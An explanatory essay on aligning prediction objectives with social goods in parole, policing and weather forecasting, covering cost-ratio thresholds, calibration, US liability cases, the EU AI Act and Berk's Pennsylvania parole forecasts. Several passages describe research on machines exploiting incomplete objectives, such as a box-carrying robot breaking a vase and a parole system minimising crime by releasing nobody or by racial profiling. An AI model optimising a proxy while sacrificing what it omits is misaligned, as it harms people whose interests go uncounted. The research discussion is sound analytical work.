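# Aligning a machine's objective with the social good when the objective is not money: parole, policing and weather prediction

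## When a machine's objective is something other than money

Parole boards, police forces and weather services all act on predictions, and all three now get many of them from computer models. These models use records of past cases, such as released prisoners or days of weather, to estimate how likely an event is in a new case, such as another arrest, a burglary on a given street or rain tomorrow. A model's objective is the measurable quantity its designers build it to maximize or minimize. For a weather model this might be the average error in temperature, and for a parole model the number of wrong predictions. Researchers in artificial intelligence use "alignment" to mean making such an objective agree with what people want from the system.

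The law has long made wrongdoers pay in order to bring conduct into line with what society wants. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) examines how that threat works when a machine makes the harmful choice. Its "robots" include programs with no body, such as a parole algorithm. A fine works on a person because the person dislikes losing money and can see the loss coming. A program picks whichever option scores best on its objective, so a fine affects its choice only if a programmer has written the fine, or some equivalent, into that objective as a number.

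Fines can fairly easily align a share-trading program with the social good, because they reduce the profit it maximises. Lemley and Casey worry more about systems with other objectives. A policing or parole algorithm might minimise the chance that a released offender commits another crime. A weather system might maximise successful predictions, and a surgical robot might maximise the success of the operation without accounting for side effects that appear later. Because these objectives don't include money, a fine of any size would not change what the systems do. To build deterrence into them, someone must put unlike things on one scale, such as crimes and months of liberty, or false storm alarms and missed storms. Lemley and Casey note that this scale need not be money.

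Courts can still fine the people who built or own the machine, and Lemley and Casey expect some of that pressure to affect its design. But they expect the process to be messy, because the designer, data supplier, owner and user will each argue that another of them should pay, and a company's programmers may know little about its legal costs. The pressure on a public agency is often weaker still, because legal immunities shield it from many claims.

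Even a willing designer has a hard job, because someone must list what can go wrong, decide which harms to forbid and which only to discourage, estimate how likely each one is, and put a figure on it. The program needs these figures before any harm occurs. Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, mostly avoids setting them in advance, because a jury picks the amount after the injury, with the facts in front of it.

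### A ban or a price

Lemley and Casey describe two ways to write a law into a program, using a red light as their example. The first is an absolute ban. A programmer can write an if-then rule that the car must not enter the junction if the light is red or, in a program that weighs options against one another, set an infinite penalty for doing so. Either way, the car never crosses on red, whatever it might gain. The second is a finite penalty, which treats the law as a price. The program then counts a red light as a small chance of a modest fine plus a somewhat higher chance of a crash, and the car crosses whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost.

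Absolute bans and penalties that a program weighs against its other goals both have drawbacks. A car that is absolutely banned from running red lights will stay at the light even if a truck is about to hit it. Human drivers know that the rule has exceptions, but the program has only the exceptions its designer thought to write down. A penalty allows the program to break the rule in such cases, but also in cases where society would rather it did not, because the program will break the rule whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. Lemley and Casey recall the "bad man" of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. They still expect most legal rules to be given to machines as penalties, since a machine with many absolute bans can hardly operate.

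American negligence law has a standard rule for how high the price should be. Judge Learned Hand stated it in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss from the accident. A careful person takes the precaution when B is less than P times L. Suppose a town can salt a road for $1,000 and expects $40,000 of damage if the road freezes untreated. It should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 2.5 per cent, since 2.5 per cent of $40,000 is $1,000. (Lemley and Casey apply the inequality to the decision to do harm, which reverses it, so leaving the risk alone is cheaper when B is greater than PL.) Dividing by L turns the rule into a probability cut-off, P > B/L, which applies directly to a system that makes predictions.

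### What a prediction model learns

Engineers train a model on past cases, each paired with its recorded outcome, called the label. For parole, the label might be whether the person was arrested within three years of release. A formula called the loss function scores the model's errors on these cases, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the model to reduce that score. The label is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. A parole board wants to know about crimes, but nobody has a record of every crime, so the model learns from arrests. For each person, the model produces a risk score, a number or category representing the predicted chance of arrest.

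A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive predicts an event that does not happen, as when a parole board keeps a prisoner who would not have committed a crime if released. A false negative misses an event that does happen, as when the board releases a prisoner who then commits a crime. A single probability is harder to call wrong, because a forecast of 30 per cent is compatible with either outcome, so people judge probabilities over many forecasts.

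One such test is calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 30 per cent of those days. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts put the chance of rain between 40 and 49 per cent. Rain followed 8 of those 15, or 53 per cent, so they were a little low.

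Calibration is a weak test on its own. If 26.5 per cent of a group of released prisoners go on to offend, a model that gives every one of them a risk of 26.5 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the board distinguish higher-risk prisoners from lower-risk ones. The Brier score gives such a model a worse result than a calibrated model that does separate them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The score also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent can get the best expected score only by forecasting 30 per cent. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*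 (2025) points out that weather forecasters took an interest in such rules because they reward honesty.

### From a probability to a decision

A probability does not yet say what to do. Write p for the chance that a given prisoner will commit a new crime, c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative. If the board holds him, it makes a mistake only if he would have stayed out of trouble, so the expected cost of holding is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it releases him, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Holding is the cheaper course when

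(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

and a little rearranging gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the board should act. Silva Filho and colleagues give the same formula for the opposite case, in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative and the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent.

Costs can be measured in units other than dollars, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan also shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves all the decisions unchanged. So a parole board can get the common scale that Lemley and Casey ask for by choosing a cost ratio, meaning how many false positives it judges as bad as one false negative, without putting a value on a crime or a year of liberty. The rule does depend on calibration,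 because a cut-off of 9 per cent is unreliable if the people whom the model puts at 9 per cent offend at twice that rate. With a calibrated model, a board that changes its mind about the ratio only has to move the threshold. Designers can also build the ratio into the training, as they have for some parole forecasts.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model sorts 1,000 prisoners who come up for parole into four groups: 200 with a 5 per cent risk of a new crime, 300 at 15 per cent, 300 at 30 per cent and 200 at 60 per cent. If the board released them all, it could expect 10 + 45 + 90 + 120 = 265 to offend. If it judges one new offender as bad as ten needless detentions, it should hold anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 10), about 9 per cent, which means everyone except the lowest group. Of those 800 people, 545 would have committed no crime, and 10 of the 200 it releases go on to offend. If the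 board instead weighs the two errors equally, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. It then holds 200 people, 80 of them needlessly, and 145 of the 800 it releases offend.

The table prices each possible policy at both ratios, counting one needless detention as one unit of cost.

| Who stays in prison | People held | Needless detentions | New offenders among those released | Total cost at 10:1 | Total cost at 1:1 |
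|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 265 | 2,650 | 265 |
| The 60% group | 200 | 80 | 145 | 1,530 | 225 |
| 30% and above | 500 | 290 | 55 | 840 | 345 |
| 15% and above | 800 | 545 | 10 | 645 | 555 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 735 | 0 | 735 | 735 |

The model and the prisoners are the same in both cost columns, but 600 people stay in prison or go home depending on how many needless detentions the board would accept to prevent one new crime. The board cannot get that ratio from data, but it need not be very exact. Holding the 15 per cent group means 255 needless detentions to stop 45 offenders, so the board should hold that group at any ratio above about 5.7 to 1. It should hold the 5 per cent group only above 19 to 1. Any ratio between those two gives the same 800. A programmer would write a ban on new crimes as an infinite weight on them, which puts the threshold at zero, so nobody with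 any risk at all goes home.

This calculation counts a shoplifter and a murderer alike as one new offender. It treats detention as preventing a crime, when it may only postpone it, and leaves out how more time in prison affects a person's later conduct. The biggest omission is the burden of prison itself. The model penalizes only errors, so it counts nothing against detaining someone who would have offended, even though the cell, the guards and the lost months are the same whether or not he would have.

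Elkan found a similar mistake in a set of German bank-loan data. Its cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases. He advises measuring all costs from one baseline, preferably the state of affairs before the decision. If the baseline for parole is release without a new crime, holding a person has a full cost of K, and releasing them has an average cost of p × H, where p is the probability that they commit a new crime if released and H is the cost of that crime. The Hand formula then applies with the prison term as the burden, and the board should hold the person when p > K/H.

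Suppose a new crime does ten times as much harm (H) as a prison term (K). Counting the harm of every prison term, and not only the mistaken ones, raises the threshold for keeping someone in prison from 9 to 10 per cent, and the same 800 people stay in. The correction matters more when H and K are close. If they are equal, a board that counts only errors would still hold the 60 per cent group. A board that counts every term would release them, because holding them would take 200 terms to prevent 120 crimes.

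### Four choices at which the goal can be lost

Between the thing people want and the thing the system does lie four choices: the label, the loss function, the threshold and the action.

A model learns to predict the label it is trained on. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law, so two people who behave identically may have different arrest records. Only released prisoners can be rearrested, so the model has no labels for those whom the parole board kept in and learns nothing directly about them. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Lemley and Casey mention a related danger, that a machine might minimise recidivism (repeat offending), as its designers asked, by racial profiling.

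The loss function determines which errors training works hardest to remove, and these may not be the errors that matter to the user. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the Brier score equals the area under a curve that plots a model's loss at every possible threshold, when users set the threshold to match their costs. The score therefore gives every cost ratio equal weight, including ratios that nobody would adopt. Among the 1,000 prisoners, if a cruder model cannot tell the 30 per cent group from the 60 per cent group and puts all 500 at 42 per cent, its Brier score worsens by 0.0108. A board with a 10:1 ratio still makes the same decisions, because it holds all 500 either way. If the model instead confuses the 5 and 15 per cent groups and puts those 500 people at 11 per cent, its Brier score worsens by only 0.0012. But 11 per cent is above the board's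 threshold, so the board now holds all 1,000 prisoners, including 190 people in the lowest group who would have stayed out of trouble. The model with the better Brier score is therefore the worse choice for this board.

The choice of threshold implies a judgement about how bad the two errors are relative to each other, even when nobody has thought about it. Elkan notes that standard learning methods are designed to maximise accuracy, so in effect they set the threshold at 50 per cent. A parole board that takes a yes-or-no answer from such a method therefore gives the two errors equal weight (a 1:1 ratio) by default.

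The action is what people do once the threshold is crossed, and the prediction does not determine it. A parole board can hold a person with a 60 per cent risk, release him under close supervision, or find him drug treatment. The best choice depends on how much each option would change the outcome, which a risk score does not measure. Actions also generate data. A crime forecast sends officers to a street, and the arrests they make there become labels for the next round of training. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Weather forecasts do not create one, because they do not affect whether it rains.

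### When the objective leaves something out

A system may also do exactly what its objective requires when the objective leaves out something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a mathematical model to work out how much harm this can do. People in the model want more of each of several goods, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. The machine's objective covers only some of these goods, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise that objective.

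*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose total value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only combinations for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the machine maximises happiness alone. It starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6. Spare resources at first let happiness rise to about 3.6 with no loss of beauty, which brings the total to nearly 6.6. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty. At 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, the total is back to 6. The machine continues because happiness is still rising, and it stops only at about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, having given up two units of beauty for the last quarter-unit of happiness.

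*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves in its first theorem that this outcome is general. If the process settles, every good omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could give up a little of an omitted good, use the freed resources for a good that the objective includes, and score higher.

That does not yet show that people end up worse off. The second theorem shows that, if an omitted good can fall far enough, the loss can exceed any limit in exactly those worlds where going far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either out of reach or bad. Diminishing returns are one way to guarantee this condition. Each further unit of a good then adds less value for the resources it takes, until it adds practically nothing.

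Neth accepts the first theorem but criticises the conditions of the second. If his example starts from 2 units of each good, a total of 4, the machine again ends at about 4.25, and people are slightly better off because beauty could not fall below zero. The conditions also exclude any scale of value with a worst possible point, though an incomplete objective can still do damage on such a scale. He proposes a simpler test, which is met when some omitted good is now above its minimum and every attainable world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the incomplete objective must then eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start, though neither result shows how soon.

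The objective that Lemley and Casey imagine for a parole algorithm closely fits the pattern. It counts only crime by released prisoners, which the algorithm can reduce to zero by releasing nobody. The objective omits prisoners' liberty, which then falls to its minimum. Neth's test here is whether a parole system that releases no one is worse than the present one, and most people would say it is.

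Adding the missing good to an objective does not fully solve the problem, because the objective can still trade goods against one another at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that include everything people value but have this flaw. They prove that any outcome from which no good can rise without another falling, even one that people rank very low, is the best outcome, or very nearly so, under some objective of this kind. In their example, a restaurant's software values both meals served and customer satisfaction and has accurate figures for each, yet it serves as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers. Similarly, in the example of the 1,000 prisoners, a board that sets the ratio at 20 to 1 counts needless detention as a harm but still holds everyone.

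How much harm a faulty objective does in practice depends on how strongly the system optimises it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of machines exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless, and that designers could typically repair the objective. In their model, disaster comes from pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes with great competence, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. A risk score that a parole board may overrule is a very weak optimiser by that standard, so partial losses are more likely than the extreme ones in the theorems.

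Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave every good omitted from the objective as it found it, or people could revise the objective frequently, each time choosing the goods that matter most at that moment. Neth objects that people used a proxy because they lacked the measurements that both remedies require. As a fallback, he suggests running the system on the best available objective, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better objective. This may not reach the best outcome, but it requires only that somebody can tell whether things are improving.

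## What the law charges parole boards, police and weather services for their errors

A designer who needs a figure for the harm of a wrongful release or a missed storm might start with the damages a court would make the agency pay. The threat of damages gives a private company a rough price for the injuries it causes. For much of American history, however, nobody could sue the government for such injuries, as Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, an overview for the US Congress. Legislatures have since allowed many suits, but they still protect the kinds of judgement that parole boards, police and forecasters make.

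### A murder by a parolee

In the 1970s, California paroled a man named Thomas five years into a sentence of 1 to 20 years for attempted rape. The sentence had come with a recommendation against parole, and a state mental hospital had earlier held him as a sex offender "not amenable to treatment". Five months after his release, he tortured and killed a 15-year-old girl. Her family sued the officials responsible for $2 million, alleging that they knew how likely he was to commit another violent crime. There had been no trial when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Martinez v. California* (1980), so the justices assumed the allegations were true.

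A California statute protects public bodies and their employees from liability for "any injury resulting from determining whether to parole or release a prisoner". The Court unanimously rejected the family's argument that this statute had deprived the girl of her life without due process of law. The justices accepted that immunity might lead a parole board to take somewhat greater risks, but they compared it to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour instead of 45. A legislature that chooses the higher limit makes deaths more likely but does not deprive any particular victim of life. On this view, a legislature may choose the level of risk in a parole system, much as a board chooses a threshold.

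The family also sued under Section 1983, a federal law that allows suits against state officials who violate constitutional rights. A state immunity statute cannot block such a claim, but this one failed too. The justices found that Thomas was not the board's agent, that the board did not know this girl faced any special danger, and that her death was too remote a consequence of the release. They did not decide whether a parole officer could be liable in other circumstances.

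California law therefore imposed no liability for a wrongful release. The statute also covers decisions to keep someone in prison, so a needless detention carried no liability either. As Elkan showed, a parole board can set its threshold from the ratio of the two errors' costs alone, but that ratio gives no threshold when both costs are zero.

### A storm that the forecast missed

On Friday 21 November 1980, the fishing boats Sea Fever and Fairwind left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. By the time the service issued a gale warning early on Saturday, the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back. Winds rose above 70 knots, with seas of 30 to 40 feet. The Fairwind sank, killing three men, and the storm swept a fourth off the Sea Fever.

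The families blamed a weather buoy on Georges Bank. Its wind readings had become erratic in September, and the national weather centre had stopped passing them to forecasters. A buoy due to replace it had broken loose, and so had a stand-in. The trial judge found the government negligent and, according to the magazine Weatherwise, awarded $1.25 million. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It doubted the finding of negligence but ruled that the government owed nothing even if the finding was right.

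The reason was the discretionary-function exception. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many injuries that its employees cause, but it excludes claims based on an employee's use of discretion, even if the employee abused that discretion, so proving that an official chose badly is not enough. The fishermen's families sued under a maritime law, to which the court applied the same exception.

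The families relied on an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had held the government liable for a lighthouse that had gone dark. The First Circuit distinguished that case because the official list of lights showed the lighthouse as working, whereas nobody had told the fishermen that the buoy was. They had relied on the forecast, which depends on countless choices about buoys, computers and staff. If judges could call one of those choices unreasonable, they could do the same with any of them, and would end up deciding how much the country should spend on weather forecasting. The court added that forecasts fail often, so paying for even a small proportion of the failures would burden public funds without limit. Later courts have followed this reasoning. A Justice Department brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a 2001 decision that protected the Weather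 Service from liability when it failed to warn swimmers of riptides.

The exception does not cover everything a federal employee does. LSU Law Center's *Ministerial Tasks* contrasts two Supreme Court cases. Aircraft inspectors had broad freedom to decide what to check, so the government was not liable for a defect they missed. But a regulation fixed how to test polio vaccine, so the exception did not apply when an official approved a bad batch. A federal agency that picked a threshold for a risk score would probably be making a protected policy choice. If it then ordered its staff to always follow the threshold, the exception might well not cover an employee who misapplied it.

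Courts still disagree about whether the government is liable for careless mistakes. In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house in Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and handcuffed a resident. The team leader blamed his personal GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's suit in 2025 but left the lower court to decide whether the discretionary-function exception applied, as the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains. In October 2026 the appeals court decided that it did, because of its own earlier rulings. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules*, all three judges urged the full court to reconsider those rulings and to treat policy decisions differently from careless mistakes. They also let the family sue the team leader, since a jury could find that he had not taken reasonable steps to identify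 the house. For now, he is the only person who might have to pay for the error.

### A restraining order that the police did not enforce

Both Martinez and Brown concerned predictions. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which the police had already been warned. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. One evening in June 1999 he took their three daughters, aged 10, 9 and 7, without arranging it with her. According to her complaint, she repeatedly contacted the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, between about 7:30 p.m. and 12:50 a.m., and they kept telling her to wait. At about 3:20 a.m. the husband arrived at the police station and opened fire, and officers shot him dead. They found the girls' bodies in his truck.

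Colorado law said that an officer "shall arrest" a person, or seek a warrant, when there was good evidence that the person had violated a restraining order. Gonzales argued that this gave her a right to enforcement, and that the town had taken it from her without due process. The Court rejected her claim seven to two. The majority held that police have long kept discretion even under laws that seem to require arrests, and that Colorado had not given her a personal right to one. It also doubted that such a right could count as property, partly because it had no ascertainable monetary value. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that states had passed laws like Colorado's to end police discretion in domestic violence cases.

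The U.S. Supreme Court noted at the end of its opinion that the Constitution does not generally make police departments pay for crimes that better policing might have prevented, but that Colorado was free to do so. Some states have done so, and Justice Stevens cited decisions in Oregon and Tennessee that allowed suits against police who ignored restraining orders. Such an order names the person in danger and the person who threatens her, and it tells the police what to do. A court can set damages for ignoring it much more easily than for failing to patrol the right street.

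### The case for immunity

California's courts justified the parole statute by reasoning that fear of lawsuits would make boards timid, discourage trial releases and keep many prisoners locked up without good reason. The cost formula for parole supports their reasoning, because charging a board for only one of its two errors can do more harm than charging it for neither. If a board had to pay damages for every crime by a parolee but nothing for a needless detention, its threshold would fall to zero, as it does under a ban on new crimes.

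The First Circuit worried about a similar effect at sea. Another appeals court had held in a New York case that once the Coast Guard marked a wreck with a buoy, it had to do so adequately, even if that took two or three buoys. An official with money for only one buoy might then place none, because the government would be liable for a poor warning but not for a missing one.

The justices in Martinez asked only whether a reasonable legislature could think that lawsuits make parole boards more timid, not whether lawsuits actually have that effect. Immunity removes compensation as well as deterrence, so the family of a parolee's victim bears the whole loss. A state could pay victims from a public fund, whoever was at fault, without changing the board's incentives, but it would still need some other way to make the board careful.

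### Rules in place of prices

The law can also restrict how an agency uses a prediction without putting a price on its errors. The best-known American example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because their formula was a trade secret, and that they described groups of offenders, not him.

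The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for instance, whether an offender can safely stay in the community under supervision, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must warn that the tool's formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The report must also warn that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than it should, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

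These rules limit how judges use the score but do not change the score itself. They also depend heavily on the judge's own account of the decision, because a judge influenced by a "high risk" label can usually find other reasons for a long sentence. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits the sale or use of an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot support such a prediction by themselves.

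The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The ban concerns predictions about people, so it generally doesn't cover a forecast of burglaries by street.

Other tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending are legal, but most are in the Act's "high-risk" category. That category also includes some tools that help police evaluate evidence or help judges research and interpret the law, but not weather forecasting. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

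The ban on European police using systems that predict offending from profiling alone has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties for police and justice tools were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The ban is in a separate chapter, so it still applies. As of December 2026, the makers of other risk tools have another year before the new duties begin. Data-protection law already applies to both kinds of system.

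A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The penalty for a public authority is uncertain, because the Act leaves each member state to decide how far fines apply to such bodies.

### Who fills the gaps in an objective

None of these rules gives a designer the cost ratio, but the designer still has to write an objective, and it will leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such an objective to a contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Objectives have gaps for much the same reasons. A designer may overlook a situation, decide that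 covering it is not worth the effort, or have no technique for teaching it to a machine.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase, because she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Courts and customs add these unwritten terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that machines will need a comparable ability to predict what a community would punish and to count that against an action.

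Economists who study pay warn that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, strongly rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. A parole system judged on rearrests has the same weakness, because no comparable figure exists for the prisoners it could safely have released.

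The contract comparison assumes that somebody will fill the gaps, but in the American cases the courts mostly declined to. The family in Martinez wanted the court to enforce a duty not to release a man the board knew to be dangerous, but California's legislature had ruled out damages for breaching such a duty. The judges in Brown refused to say how good a forecast must be. In Castle Rock the statute imposed a duty, but the majority still read discretion into it. The Wisconsin court did add terms, though only for the people who use the score.

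Officials still face informal penalties such as public criticism, lost reputation and guilt, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also count. For parole boards these penalties are lopsided, because the public can trace a parolee's murder to a decision but cannot see a needless detention, which is also missing from a model's training data. Much of the boards' reluctance to release people may therefore remain despite their immunity from lawsuits. Weather forecasters face more balanced criticism, because the public finds out within days about both false alarms and missed storms.

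A machine that learned how bad each error is from what a community punishes would also learn this imbalance. It would learn from court judgments that a parole board's errors carry no penalty, and from newspapers that only releases are dangerous. It could not learn from either how much harm a needless year in prison does, so the board or the legislature has to supply that figure.

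## Pennsylvania's parole board and forecasts that weigh one error above another

In September 2008, after two parolees shot and killed two police officers, Governor Edward Rendell of Pennsylvania called for an independent review of the state's prisons and its parole board. In January 2009, after another parolee committed two murders, he asked the legislature for fixed sentences for repeat violent offenders. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency in the US Justice Department, then paid for a new method of forecasting which prisoners would be dangerous if paroled. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, began building it in 2010. Berk (2016) describes the forecasts and tries to measure their effects in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*.

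American parole boards had used forecasts of some kind since the 1920s. Berk complained in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions* that these forecasts almost always treated a needless detention and a new crime as equally bad, although nobody had decided that they were. He wanted the people who use a forecast to first state how bad each error is relative to the other, so that the model could take this into account.

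### Three outcomes and hundreds of trees

Berk's model forecast whether each prisoner, if released, would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested only for some other crime, or not arrested at all. Violent crime included murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery, arson and aggravated assault, but also simple assault, which can involve little or no injury. A board member who saw a forecast of "violent" therefore could not tell a likely killer from someone likely to get into a scuffle. What counts as violent can also depend on public feeling. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) used the same three outcomes for people facing a first hearing after arrest, and some officials wanted to count child pornography offences as violent even where no assault had occurred.

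The method, called random forests, combines many classification trees. An algorithm builds each tree by splitting past cases into groups, one question at a time. The first question might be whether a person is under 23, if that best separates those who were later in trouble from those who were not. The algorithm then splits each of the two groups by the question that works best within it, and it stops when further questions no longer help much. For each final group, or leaf, the tree predicts the most common outcome among its cases.

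A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its data, so a random forest uses several hundred. Each tree is built from a different random sample of past cases, with only a few randomly chosen characteristics considered at each question. A new case goes through every tree, and the outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast. Berk also gave the board a reliability rating of low, medium or high, based on how consistently the trees voted. Because there were three possible outcomes, the winning one could have less than half the votes.

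### How a cost ratio gets into the trees

Berk had already built a cost ratio into a random forest for Philadelphia's probation and parole department. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes that project, which aimed to predict which of the department's clients would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The department wanted to use the forecasts to decide whom to supervise more closely, and nobody would go to prison because of one. Of the 30,000 past cases in the training data, only 322, or 1.1 per cent, involved such a charge.

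An ordinary tree fails to predict an event this rare, because in almost every leaf most people face no murder charge. A forest of such trees therefore predicts that nobody will be charged. It is right about 99 per cent of the time, but every error is a missed killing or attempted killing.

The researchers therefore asked the department's officials how bad each error was. The officials thought missing a murderer was very serious. A false alarm did not trouble them much, because its main result was extra supervision and services, which might do the person good anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, the officials judged a missed murderer to be about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

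The programmer builds that number into the model through the random samples. Suppose one leaf holds 200 past clients, 20 of whom later faced a murder charge. The tree predicts no charge, because the other 180 are the majority. If the programmer instead draws people with a murder charge ten times as often as everyone else, the same leaf holds roughly 200 charged cases and 180 others, and the tree predicts a charge. In general, if charged cases are k times as likely to enter the sample, a leaf in which a share p of people faced charges predicts a charge when k × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1). This is the threshold that the cost formula gives for a ratio of k to 1. The new mix also changes the questions that lead to each leaf, because the algorithm picks the ones that best separate the cases in each tree's sample.

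Because the forest combines the votes of many trees, it doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. Berk and colleagues adjusted the samples by trial and error until there were about 10 false positives for every false negative. They tested each tree on the cases left out of its sample and counted 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of 9.5 to 1. Ratios between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 changed the results too little to worry the officials. The forest correctly identified 137 of the 322 people who faced charges, and it did about as well on cases that weren't used to build it.

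However, a forecast that makes ten false positives for each false negative is not the same as one that treats a false negative as ten times as bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners, a board that treated a missed offender as ten times as bad as a needless detention ended up with 545 needless detentions and 10 missed offenders, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. In Philadelphia, the forest made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. If a false positive counts as 1 and a false negative as 10, those errors total 1,764 + 1,850 = 3,614, whereas a department that singled out nobody would have missed all 322 people, for a total of 3,220. By the officials' own ratio, the forecasts were slightly worse than none. They are better than none only if a missed charge is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, or 15 times on the unseen cases.

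The officials may well have accepted 15 to 1, given how little a false alarm worried them. They may also have meant a ratio of error counts all along. A digest by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, another Justice Department agency, describes their choice as a willingness to accept more false positives than false negatives, which concerns the number of errors and not the harm each one does. The model needed a ratio of harms, and a conversation about "10 to 1" can easily produce a ratio of counts instead.

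Neither Berk's evaluation nor the longer report to the board, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016), gives the ratio used for the state parole board or names who chose it. Berk says only that the board commented on early results. The Philadelphia ratio could not simply be reused, because a false alarm there meant closer supervision, while at a parole hearing it can mean more time in prison. A single ratio would not have been enough either, because a model with three outcomes can make six kinds of error. Someone has to decide, for example, how much worse it is to predict no arrest for a future robber than for a future shoplifter.

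### What the board did with the forecasts

The law required board members to use their own judgement, so the forecasts were added to a file that already held a scored interview, a prison record and parole guidelines. They were phased in from the second half of 2012, and some arrived too late for the prisoner's hearing. Berk treated this accident as something close to a random experiment, comparing hearings where members could see the forecast with hearings where it came too late.

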